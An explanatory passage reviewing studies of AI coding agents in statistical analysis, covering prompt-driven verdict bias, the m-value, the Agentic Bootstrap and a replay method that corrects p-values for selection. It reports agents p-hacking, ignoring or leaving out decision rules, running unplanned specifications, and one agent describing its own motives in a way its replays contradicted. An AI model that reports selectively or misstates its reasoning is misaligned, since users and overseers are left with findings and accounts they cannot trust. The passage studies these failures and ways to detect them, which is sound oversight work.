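Meysam Alizadeh and three colleagues reported the other experiment on these data in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026). They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under each of three prompts. Following the procedure of the human study, the agent first wrote a plan without analysing the data, then carried it out and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable.

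The first prompt was neutral. The second added that the agent was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher laws. The third instructed the agent to try other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that found support | Codex runs that found support |
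|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Belief that the hypothesis is true | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief changed some of the agents' methods but not their answers. The average estimate for both agents went from −0.008 to −0.007 on the standardised scale, slightly away from what the persona believed. The small rises in support could easily be due to chance.

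The instruction to select supporting results raised Claude Code's rate of supportive conclusions from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed little. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation rather than estimation. They distinguish a design layer, where the agent chooses measures, samples and models, from a verdict layer, where it turns the estimates into a claim.

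Although the estimates changed little, twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate shift, and Claude Code's estimates moved in the requested direction. For Codex, the share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its specifications, but a search for negative effects would also produce fewer significantly positive estimates. Still, supportive estimates rose by only 7 percentage points, which poorly explains the 80-point rise in supportive verdicts.

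### How a missing rule changes the verdict

Some of the agents' plans contained a decision rule. One counted the hypothesis as supported if immigration had a significant negative effect on four or more of the six outcomes. Suppose that an agent with this rule gets the following invented results, where each effect is the change in support, in percentage points, when the immigrant share rises by one point:

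| Outcome | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −1.1 | 0.02 |
| Health care | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| Old age | −0.6 | 0.12 |
| Unemployment | −1.2 | 0.01 |
| Income differences | −0.9 | 0.04 |
| Housing | −0.3 | 0.45 |
| Average of all six | −0.75 | 0.07 |

Only three of the six effects are significant, so the verdict is "lack of support". If the plan has no rule, the agent can correctly report that all six effects point in the predicted direction and half are significant, then conclude that the data support the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues call this rule omission, as distinct from rule softening, where the agent states a criterion and then relaxes it.

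Rules also differ in the chance that they lead to a false verdict of support when immigration has no effect. The last two columns below show this chance in two extreme cases, with the six outcomes either independent or always moving together. Answers from the same respondents fall between these extremes.

| Rule for "support" | Verdict on the data above | Chance if independent | Chance if identical |
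|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 6 negative and significant | Lack of support | below 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Average of all six negative and significant | Lack of support | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| At least 1 of 6 negative and significant | Support | 14% | 2.5% |
| At least 4 of 6 negative, significant or not | Support | 34% | 50% |

If an agent chooses the last rule after seeing its estimates, data without any effect would meet that rule at least a third of the time. One Claude Code run did something close to this when it adopted a rule after the fact because 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the predicted direction.

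Only 3 of the 20 Claude Code runs instructed to select supporting results softened the rule in this way. More of them, 12, had plans with no explicit rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support. Under the neutral prompt, 9 of 20 plans had no explicit rule, and 2 of those 9 runs found support.

Missing rules cannot fully explain the change, however, because the number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12. Since 18 runs found support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have found it, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under the neutral prompt. Some of those rules may have been easy to satisfy. But only 2 of the 20 written conclusions quoted the plan's rule, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt, so it seems that agents often wrote a rule and then did not use it.

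The number of estimates made this easier. This table compares the average number of specifications in the plan with the number that the team or agent ran:

| Analyst | Planned | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams (random sample of 20) | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 |

Every Claude Code run produced more specifications than planned, although the agent was instructed to carry out the design exactly as written. Some of the excess is less suspicious because the planned figure counts only combinations of outcome and immigration measure, while 90% of Claude Code's plans also called for repeating the analysis without each country in turn. Still, an agent with 53 estimates and no rule for combining them can find true statements to support almost any conclusion. Codex's average is close to its planned number, but individual runs produced between 2 and 58 specifications.

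### Why belief mattered in only one experiment

Opposing beliefs changed the reported estimates in the first experiment, but a belief changed neither estimates nor verdicts in the second. Nobody has tested the differences between the two designs one at a time, so any explanation for the different results is an inference.

The most likely explanation is that the agents had different opportunities to act on their beliefs. Miao's agents had to run 100 models, with nine chances to revise their approach after seeing results, and then report one. Alizadeh's agents wrote their plan before seeing any results, which makes them most comparable to Miao's agents in round one. Opposing beliefs made almost no difference in that round, which is consistent with Alizadeh's findings.

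The two teams also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single estimate each agent picked, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate in a run. Suppose two agents fit the same 100 models, and one reports +0.01 while the other reports −0.01. Their reported estimates differ by 0.02, but their averages are identical. Averaging all the estimates can therefore reveal bias in which models an agent fits, but not in which estimate it reports.

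Other differences between the studies should also make the gap smaller in Alizadeh's. Miao's study compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh's compared one belief with none. Miao's prompt repeated the perspective in every round. Alizadeh's stated it once, before a long protocol that told agents not to tune their results and said that earlier work had found no general effect.

The choice of AI model may matter too. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed the effect of belief, and the later Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not. Newer models might resist such prompts better, but the experimental design changed at the same time. The football experiment, which used models from 2025, is some evidence that the design matters. Its sceptical and enthusiastic personas barely changed the p-values, and its agents did not have to search through 100 statistical models.

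Prompts can change a model's estimates as well as its verdicts. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models on invented data about hospital mergers with a built-in price rise. They asked the models either to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger or to "show that hospitals did not raise prices". The second wording sharply reduced the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate models under the neutral wording.

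Unlike Alizadeh's agents, these models had no plan to follow. But Allen and Peterson counted every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model that found a rise of 2% and dismissed it as insignificant would therefore appear to have changed its estimate, even though it had changed only its conclusion. The experiment shows that a stated goal can shift the reported answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the goal shifts the estimate or only the conclusion drawn from it.

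### Changed facts and changed tone

Even a correct verdict can be worded misleadingly. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) studied the reporting stage by itself. They gave an unnamed language model a finished summary of statistical results, so that it had no specifications to choose, and varied the instruction. One prompt was neutral and one asked for honesty. Two others demanded brutal criticism and a persistent search for anything that could make the results look significant, though neither asked for a false statement.

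A second AI system judged whether each of the 480 reports had the facts wrong, and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the results justified. The table gives the share of reports with changed facts and changed tone under the two demanding prompts:

| Results in the summary | Brutal criticism: facts / tone | Search for significance: facts / tone |
|---|---|---|
| A clear effect | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
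| An apparent effect that another variable explains | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| No effect, in a large enough study | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

Under the neutral prompt, neither figure exceeded 7% for any kind of result. The demand for criticism led the model to dismiss a real effect in 29 of 30 reports. This did more damage than the exaggerated findings researchers usually worry about with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An overseer who asks an agent to be as harsh as possible may get a less accurate report than one who asks for balance.

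The 100% in the bottom row is odder. The model mostly refused to claim an effect from the small study, as it should have. But it then made an error that was hardly flattery, describing the result as evidence of no effect when the study could not distinguish no effect from a missed one.

Facts and tone are less cleanly separated than the table suggests. The judge was supposed to record a change "in tone only" when the facts were right, but it often marked the same report for factual errors too. The two are easiest to tell apart where the facts hardly changed. When a large study had found nothing, the search for significance produced no factual errors, but 90% of the reports had a slanted tone, which a check of the numbers would have missed.

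### What to require of a decision rule

The estimates in such a report are easier to check than the verdict. In a separate test by Alizadeh and colleagues, both agents reproduced all 72 coefficients from the earlier immigration study when given its code. With only a description of its methods, they matched the published figures exactly about 1% of the time or less. Reproducing a verdict similarly requires a rule that anyone can apply to the estimates and get the same answer.

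An auditor should therefore ask for the rule in a form that leaves nothing to interpret, with proof that it existed before the estimates did. It has to identify the estimates that count, the direction and threshold, and what happens if a model fails to run. It should also separate evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. For the invented results above, a complete rule might be:

- Support, if the average effect across the six outcomes is negative with p < 0.05, in a specification that the plan describes in full.
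- Evidence against, if the 95% confidence interval excludes any fall in support larger than 0.5 points.
- Inconclusive, in every other case.

The interval for the average effect runs from about −1.6 to 0.1, so the verdict is "inconclusive". This is more accurate than "support" or "lack of support", and harder for an agent to dispute.

A script should then apply the rule and print the verdict before the agent writes any prose. Alizadeh's results suggest that a rule in the plan does little good if nothing forces the agent to use it. In the football study too, a simple comparison of signs caught wrong verdicts that an AI auditor had missed. The agent can still disagree with the rule's verdict, but it has to state its disagreement next to that verdict.

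An overseer can test the wording separately by giving the same table of estimates to fresh agents with opposite instructions. Any difference in their conclusions must then come from how they interpreted the estimates.

None of this protects against a search like the one Miao's agents ran. If an agent may choose its headline model from 100, it can satisfy even a strict rule about that model's p-value by choosing one that passes. The rule has to name the specification in advance, or apply to every specification in a set the agent declared before seeing any results.

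## The m-value: how unusual a reported result is

Often nobody declared a set of specifications in advance, but an auditor can still build one afterwards and find where the reported result falls in it. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. It is the share of defensible specifications whose result is at least as extreme as the reported one, doubled to allow for both directions. A value near 1 means the reported result is in the middle of what competent analysts could have found in the same data, while a value near 0 means it is at one edge.

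Write D for the dataset, A for a specification and T(D, A) for the result it gives, such as an estimate or a z-score. Π is a probability distribution over the defensible specifications and describes how likely an analyst is to choose each one. The m-value of a reported result t is

m(t; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t] }

where A varies according to Π and D stays the same. This reverses the logic of a p-value:

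| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The specification | The data |
| Varies | The dataset, under a model with no effect | The specification |
| Meaning of a small value | The data would be surprising if there were no effect | Few defensible analyses give so extreme a result |
| What the auditor must supply | A statistical model | A distribution over defensible specifications |

Suppose an agent reports that reading-club members scored 5 points higher than other pupils. An auditor collects 1,000 defensible specifications for the same 200 pupils, and 15 of them give a gap of 5 points or more. The smaller tail is 15/1,000 = 0.015, and doubling it gives m = 0.03. Even though so few specifications give such a gap, the p-value of the reported analysis could still be below 0.001, because 5 points is about 3.5 standard errors and chance would rarely produce a gap that large in that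 analysis.

The set of specifications can also come from an expert. Only 37 of the 1,728 hurricane specifications showed a significant rise in deaths for female names. If the auditor ranks the specifications by z-score, each of those 37 has an m-value of at most 2 × 37/1,728, or about 0.04.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

In statistics, a bootstrap draws new samples from the data to see how much an estimate varies. Miao and colleagues draw new analyses instead, and call their procedure the Agentic Bootstrap:

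1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents analyse the data under each persona.
3. The researchers log every specification the agents fit, including the ones they never report.
4. AI reviewers check each specification, repair faulty standard errors where they can, and reject analyses with serious errors.
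5. The specifications that pass stand in for Π, with equal weight, and the auditor finds the reported result's place among them.

The opposing personas are there to reach analyses that an agent without a stated belief might never try.

For the immigration question, 60 agents running Sonnet 4.6 fitted about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 were kept. Sorted by size, the estimates form a specification curve, and no expert had to list the specifications by hand. The median estimate was a fall in welfare support of 0.17 percentage points for each one-point rise in the immigrant share, and 71% of the estimates were negative.

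The choice of immigration measure influenced the sign of the estimate most. Using the share of residents born abroad cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, while using net migration multiplied them by about five. Miao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the sign from a description of the method alone. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it scored the positive one higher 92% of the time. An auditor can use such predictions to see why results differ, but a user can also use them to pick a method likely to give the sign they want.

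### Human reports in the agents' distribution

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. The middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and any human result outside that range has an m-value below 0.05. The range is lopsided because the agents' results tend to be negative. A positive effect with a p-value of 0.003 falls outside it, while a negative effect with a p-value of 0.000001 falls inside.

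If the human teams had picked at random from the agents' specifications, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column shows what that would imply:

| | Human reports | Random picks from the agents' set |
|---|---|---|
| m below 0.05 | 13.5% | 5% |
| m below 0.01 | 1.8% | 1% |
| m below 0.05, among significant results only | 40% | 16.7% |

The benchmark in the bottom row is higher than 5% because significant results are already further from zero than the rest.

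Miao and colleagues consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. But their figures imply that about 34% of the human results were significant, compared with 30% of the agents' results. (Every result outside the range is significant, so the shares are 13.5/40 and 5/16.7.) Searching until a result was significant should have raised the human teams' share and produced many results just past the threshold. Instead, their share was close to the agents', and their significant results were much more extreme.

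A minority of analyses with standard errors that are far too small would produce the same pattern. AI reviewers had repaired or rejected such analyses among the agents' specifications, but Miao and colleagues kept every human specification with a usable z-score. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried, so some may be extreme because the agents' set has nothing comparable. The teams had also submitted their plans before running them, which left less room for selection.

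The statistical evidence for the excess is also weaker than it looks. Miao and colleagues tested whether the human m-values differ from an even spread and report p-values of around 10⁻¹⁰, but their test assumes that the results are independent. The 42 teams contributed about 21 specifications each, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme m-values.

The agents' set has problems of its own. An anti-immigration human team reported an effect with a z-score of −12.2, and its m-value of 0.03 means that about 65 of the agents' specifications had z-scores at least that low. Such scores are hard to reach when immigration varies only across about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, so some analyses with faulty standard errors may have passed the review.

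### Cost, stability and width

The whole set cost about $100 and can be reused for any claim about the same question and data. That figure matches 60 runs at $1.68 each, so it appears to leave out the cost of reviewing about 6,000 specifications.

Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The m-values from the original and rebuilt sets had a rank correlation of 0.93, and the two sets agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human specifications. This is above chance, since two sets that each flagged a random 13.5% of results as below 0.05 would agree on about 77%. However, roughly 63 results were flagged under only one set, about half the total flagged under the original.

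The middle 95% of the agents' effect estimates spanned 0.040, 2.8 times the width of the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Miao and colleagues conclude that the choice of analysis matters more here than sampling error. Their comparison slightly overstates the difference, because estimates from specifications that use different countries or years also differ through sampling error. If every specification were equally precise and their errors were independent, removing the sampling error would narrow the span only to about 0.037, so the conclusion probably holds.

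### Four kinds of claim

Miao and colleagues use the two values together to sort claims into four kinds. With a cut-off of 0.05 for both, the labels are:

| | m of 0.05 or more | m below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **p below 0.05** | Robust signal | Analysis-fragile |
| **p of 0.05 or more** | No effect | Inconsistent |

The reading-club claim, with a p-value below 0.001 and an m-value of 0.03, would be analysis-fragile. A report is "inconsistent" if it finds no effect when nearly all other defensible analyses find one. This label helps catch cases where a user has told an agent to make an effect disappear, which a check for p-hacking would miss.

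Two of the labels are too strong. A non-significant result is not evidence of no effect, even if it is typical. "Robust signal" is also misleading, because an m-value above 0.05 shows only that the result is not extreme among the specifications. On the immigration data, a positive effect with a z-score of 2.5 and a negative effect with a z-score of −4 would both count as robust signals, although they contradict each other. An overseer should therefore also check what share of the specifications agree with the claim in sign and significance.

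### Who generates the specifications

An m-value depends on who or what produced the specifications. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an anti-immigration result look ordinary without changing the result or the data. In the reading club example, if the auditor adds 250 specifications from agents who strongly believe in reading clubs, and 50 of them give a gap of at least 5 points, the tail becomes 65/1,250 and the m-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10. An auditor with an interest in the outcome could add a persona to defend a claim, or leave one out to discredit it.

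Miao and colleagues accept this dependence. They define the m-value only relative to a declared distribution, and ask auditors to fix and publish the model, personas and prompts. This makes an m-value reproducible, at least until the vendor withdraws the model, but it doesn't show that the chosen distribution is the right one. The agreement between Claude Code and Codex is reassuring about the choice of model, but it is little evidence about the choice of personas, which they did not vary in that check.

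Personas may also be losing their effect on newer models. In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment on three models. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, much as in the original. With the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its persona. If opposing personas no longer lead agents to different analyses, the set of analyses may be narrower, and the same claim would then get a smaller m-value.

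Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the data file Miao's team had published assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect the error arose when Miao's team prepared the file for release, because the persona results were similar with a corrected version. They did not recalculate the human teams' m-values.

The m-value also depends on the instructions given to the agents. Miao and colleagues told them to vary seven things in every round, including the outcome, the sample and the controls. Balaji and colleagues object that a list fixed in advance can miss real choices and so understate how much results could vary, which makes m-values too small. The instruction could also overstate the variation and make m-values too large, because an agent that has to keep varying its approach will fit some models that it would never choose to report. It is unclear which effect is greater.

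### Specifications from the same run

Each agent could see its earlier results when it designed its next ten models, so the specifications within a run are related. This makes an m-value less precise than the number of specifications suggests. If the proportion in the smaller tail is q and the K specifications are independent, the standard error of m is

2 × √(q(1 − q) / K)

If the 4,392 specifications were independent, an m-value of 0.03 would have a margin of error of about 0.007. But they came from 60 runs, with about 73 surviving from each, and specifications from the same run may tend to land in the tail together. If that correlation were 0.1, the 4,392 specifications would give only about as much precision as 530 independent ones. The margin of error would grow to about 0.02, for a range of 0.01 to 0.05.

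Miao and colleagues handle this by resampling whole runs when they calculate uncertainty, which is the standard remedy. This widens the interval but doesn't change the m-value itself, so an agent whose models passed review more often still has more influence on it. An auditor can check whether this matters by recalculating the m-value with equal weight for each run. When Gunsilius and colleagues did this for one of their own claims, the m-value rose only from 0.23 to 0.25.

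### When the best analysis is unusual

An m-value measures how common a result is, and the best analysis may be uncommon. In the reading-club data, adjusting for last year's score reduces the standard error from about 1.4 points to 1. A gap of 3 points then has a z-score of 3.0 instead of 2.1. If most agents don't adjust, the careful analyst's result will look extreme because it is more precise. Ranking by effect size avoids this problem unless the better method also changes the estimate.

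The review step does not solve this either, because it removes specifications with serious errors but counts a barely defensible one that passes as much as the best. Del Giudice and Gangestad's objection to hand-built curves therefore applies here too, where no expert has compared the thousands of specifications. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how people respond to alternative analyses, adds that no multiverse is the "correct" one.

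The set can also mix different questions. Miao and colleagues compared all the human results with one pool covering six outcomes and several measures of immigration. A finding about housing might look extreme in that pool only because most of the pool concerns something else. An auditor can avoid this by keeping only specifications with the same estimand as the claim, though this makes the set smaller.

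Someone still has to decide which specifications belong, and seeing the results first could influence that decision. The viewer that Balaji and colleagues built for ForkSCOPE partly guards against this. It shows reviewers each fork, its options and how much the fork contributes to differences in results, but hides which direction any option moves the results. An auditor could prune a set of specifications in the same way before calculating an m-value.

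### When a typical result is wrong

A claim can have a large m-value and still be unsound, because agents that all make the same mistake, such as adjusting for hours of reading, will all produce typical results. Miao and colleagues offer no remedy for errors that all the agents share.

A typical result can also come from selection. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data with a request from a pro-immigration think tank to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression for each of the six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed (p = 0.012) because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

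To calculate the m-value, they collected 811 specifications from 60 runs under pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral versions of the request. About 12% had a z-score at least as low as the reported −2.63, so the m-value was 0.23. Under Miao's labels, this would count as a robust signal, even though the other 88% of specifications gave a less negative result.

But the agent had chosen its outcome by comparing results. Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on random subsets of the countries. It was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the p-value was at least as small as the original as it was across all subsets. Picking the best of six similar regressions can make a p-value too small while leaving the result well within the range that other agents find. An m-value cannot reveal this kind of selection because it is computed with the data held fixed, so it cannot show whether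 the agent would have chosen differently with different data.

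## Data with no real effects: rerunning the agent to correct its p-value

Whether an agent would have made different choices on other data matters most when the agent is searching for a significant result. How readily agents do this depends on how the user words the request. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), at Stanford, tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* by running the two agents in 640 sessions on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Their eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find something.

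In Balani and Panda's summary, both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary requests. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through specifications. Their estimates then grew most in studies whose design left the most choices open. Observational studies are therefore probably more vulnerable to this kind of search than randomised experiments, which also held up better when human analysts repeated a hundred published studies.

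The agents were therefore refusing requests that were described as p-hacking more than they were refusing to p-hack, and a user can prompt a search for significant results without meaning to. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result first, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Twenty unrelated variables would make 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would be significant by chance.

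### A programme that did nothing

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often an open-ended request ends in a false finding. They generated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants, a random half of whom took part in the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which included employment, earnings and psychological distress, at 6 or 12 months.

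The prompt said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. It invited the agent to compare outcomes and groups of participants, and told it to discuss the exploratory nature of its findings. A codebook fixed the type of regression and standard error.

If the agents had chosen their analyses without regard to the results, about 5% of their headline findings would have been significant. The actual share was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% for GPT-6-Luna. Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one false positive in at most 90% of datasets, no matter how the outcomes were related, so GPT-6-Luna must also have searched through subgroups or adjustments.

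The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran scripts that Luna had written for trials of this kind on new data with no real effect, the scripts gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a 5% test should. The false findings arose because Luna mainly reported each script's result on datasets where the script happened to give a small p-value, so an overseer who reran the code and checked the method would find nothing wrong.

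### The selection multiplier

A p-value of 0.03 means that, if there were no effect, 3% of datasets would give a result at least that extreme. That is a share of all such datasets, including many on which the agent would have reported a different analysis. An overseer sees this analysis only when the agent has chosen it, so the relevant share is the one among datasets on which the agent would choose it. Statisticians call the study of such problems selective inference.

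Suppose there are 10,000 datasets without an effect, and a particular analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of them. The agent chooses this analysis in 10% of all the datasets (1,000), but in 24.2% of those 300 (about 73). The corrected p-value is the share of the 1,000 datasets where the agent chooses this analysis that have a p-value of 0.03 or less, which is about 73/1,000, or 0.073.

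Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse, gives the same answer. With u for the reported p-value:

Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen)

For a valid test without an effect, Pr(p ≤ u) is simply u. Gunsilius and colleagues call the rest of the right-hand side the selection multiplier, λ:

corrected p = u × λ(u), where λ(u) = Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen)

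In the example, λ is 0.242/0.10 = 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42 = 0.073. A multiplier of 1 means that the choice did not depend on whether the result was this favourable, so the p-value needs no correction. Each multiplier applies only to one analysis and one p-value, so an auditor cannot reuse it for the agent's other findings.

In practice, an auditor measures two rates. One is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result is at least as favourable as the reported one (a₁), and the other is how often it does so when the result is less favourable (a₀). The formula then becomes

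corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

The denominator is the overall probability that the agent will choose the analysis. The formula doesn't require a list of the other analyses the agent might have run.

### Replaying the agent

The procedure needs other datasets, and it takes them from the original one:

1. Run the agent once on the full data and keep its script and its p-value, u.
2. Draw many random subsamples, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants.
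3. Run the original script on each subsample. Those with a p-value of u or less go into the favourable group, and the rest into the other group.
4. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subsample, and repeat this for many subsamples from each group.
5. Count how often these replays choose the original analysis in each group, which gives a₁ and a₀.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary data, because an agent can react to anything in its files. A standard bootstrap draws participants with replacement, which would create duplicates that an agent might notice. In early experiments, agents noticed that the codebook and the data disagreed about the sample size and spent part of the analysis on the discrepancy. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore update such numbers for every subsample. When observations come in clusters, such as respondents within a country, they keep each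 cluster whole.

Two agents rarely write identical scripts, so the procedure compares what they say they tested. After finishing, each agent describes its statistical model, its null hypothesis (the statement of no effect that it tested), its outcome, its population and any exclusions. A replay must commit to its own description before it sees the original one, and then decides whether the two differ only in wording. In the reading-club example, a replay that dropped pupils who had changed school would not match an original that kept them. Differences in software or standard errors do not prevent a match.

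Nearly all the time goes into running the agent. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished script. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five, but the number is still large. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 replays for each simulated dataset, and about 3,000 for one real one. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per run for a different model and task. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400 and 3,000 about $5,000.

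### Error rates after correction

The corrected p-value has its own margin of error because it is estimated from a limited number of replays. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore count a result as significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

They tried this with GPT-6-Luna as the agent, on the simulated trials and on data from three real experiments published in a leading economics journal. The experiments studied a workplace wellness programme, a video for mothers about how employment choices affect later income, and the ethical choices of consumers. They shuffled the records of who had received the treatment in the first two and invented a treatment that nobody had received for the third, so every significant result was a false positive.

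| Data | Datasets | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, 240 replays each | 99 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Simulated trial, 640 replays each | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness | 34 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Mothers' employment | 34 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Ethical consumers | 34 | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| The three real experiments together | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

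The correction removes nearly all the false findings, but 99 datasets are too few to show that the error rate is exactly 5%. Five false findings in 99 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Some of the reduction comes from treating a result as not significant when no replay chooses the original analysis again, which leaves nothing to calculate. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials. Where replays in both groups had chosen the analysis, the median multiplier was 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

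In a stricter check, the researchers gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and used selection rules for which they could calculate the correct p-value. One rule was to report a particular regression whatever the result. Another was to report that regression if the effect was negative and significant, and otherwise switch to the most negative alternative. On the full data, both rules led to the same regression with the same p-value of 0.026, so an overseer with only the two reports could not have told which rule Luna had followed in each. Replays left the first rule's p-value at 0.026 and raised the second's to 0.37, close to the exact answer of 0.35.

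The correction also weakens true findings. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the simulated trial with a programme that really did raise employment after 12 months:

| Share of datasets with a significant result | Employment up 6.2 points | Employment up 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test fixed in advance | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Agent's chosen analysis, after correction | 49.5% | 87.9% |

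The agent's own p-value was significant every time, but this is little evidence that the agent can detect effects, because it also finds significance in 98% of datasets without one. After correction, about half of the smaller effects were no longer significant. A corrected p-value above 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that an agent's finding was false.

### Restaurant jobs and welfare support

The largest application used a study by David Card and Alan Krueger. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992. Comparing the change in employment in the two states gives an estimate of how the wage increase affected employment. Gunsilius and colleagues asked each agent to explore several defensible analyses and lead with the most statistically compelling one.

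Luna reported that the rise had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, not counting managers (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's most similar regression, which counted managers, had given 2.30 (p = 0.055). The replays used random sets of 150 restaurants:

| Agent | Chose the same analysis: favourable / other subsamples | Multiplier | Reported p | Corrected p (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% / 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 (0.052) |
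| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% / 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.028 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% / 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% / 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 (0.042) |

A finding remains significant only if the upper bound on its corrected p-value is below 0.05, so all three GPT findings lose their significance. In Luna's replays, the selection came from choosing which of four employment measures to use and whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. The agents picked each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and in one case 12.6 times as often. Yet GPT-6.1-Sol, reviewing the replays without their estimates or p-values, judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. A review of methods mostly tests what Allen and Peterson call an analyst's intelligence, the ability to find the truth, rather than its integrity,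 the willingness to base conclusions on the evidence.

In 97% of its replays, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling result. On the full data, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had still looked at those 30 results, but it chose the same analysis about nine times in ten whether or not the result was favourable, so its p-value needs no correction. In the simulated trials, however, the same model led with a false finding 74% of the time.

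Sonnet may also have recognised the data, since it named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions. Disguising the variable names and dates hardly changed the multiplier, so recognition was probably not the main reason here. But this method could miss a remembered analysis in other cases. An agent that takes its specification from a published paper may choose that specification on every subsample and get a multiplier of 1, even if the original researchers chose it after seeing the same data.

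On the immigration data, Luna's finding for the think tank, about support for the unemployed (p = 0.012), remained significant after correction. In replays, Luna chose that analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which gives the multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.030, with an upper bound still below 0.05.

After its first regression, the agent logged that it was trying the other five outcomes only as a "breadth check" and was not letting the results decide its model. The replays showed that the results did affect its choice of model, so an agent's account of its own motives is poor evidence that its choice was independent of the result. The association survives the correction, but the countries being compared differ in many other ways, so the corrected p-value is not evidence that immigration caused the lower support.

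### When agents correct themselves

Agents often notice the problem and adjust their own p-values for the number of tests they ran. The simplest such adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and the Holm correction is a slightly less severe version. In the simulated trials, where every significant finding was false, the four agents did this as follows:

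| Agent | Significant headline finding | Of those: applied a correction | Of those: corrected p in the report's opening | Of those: opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
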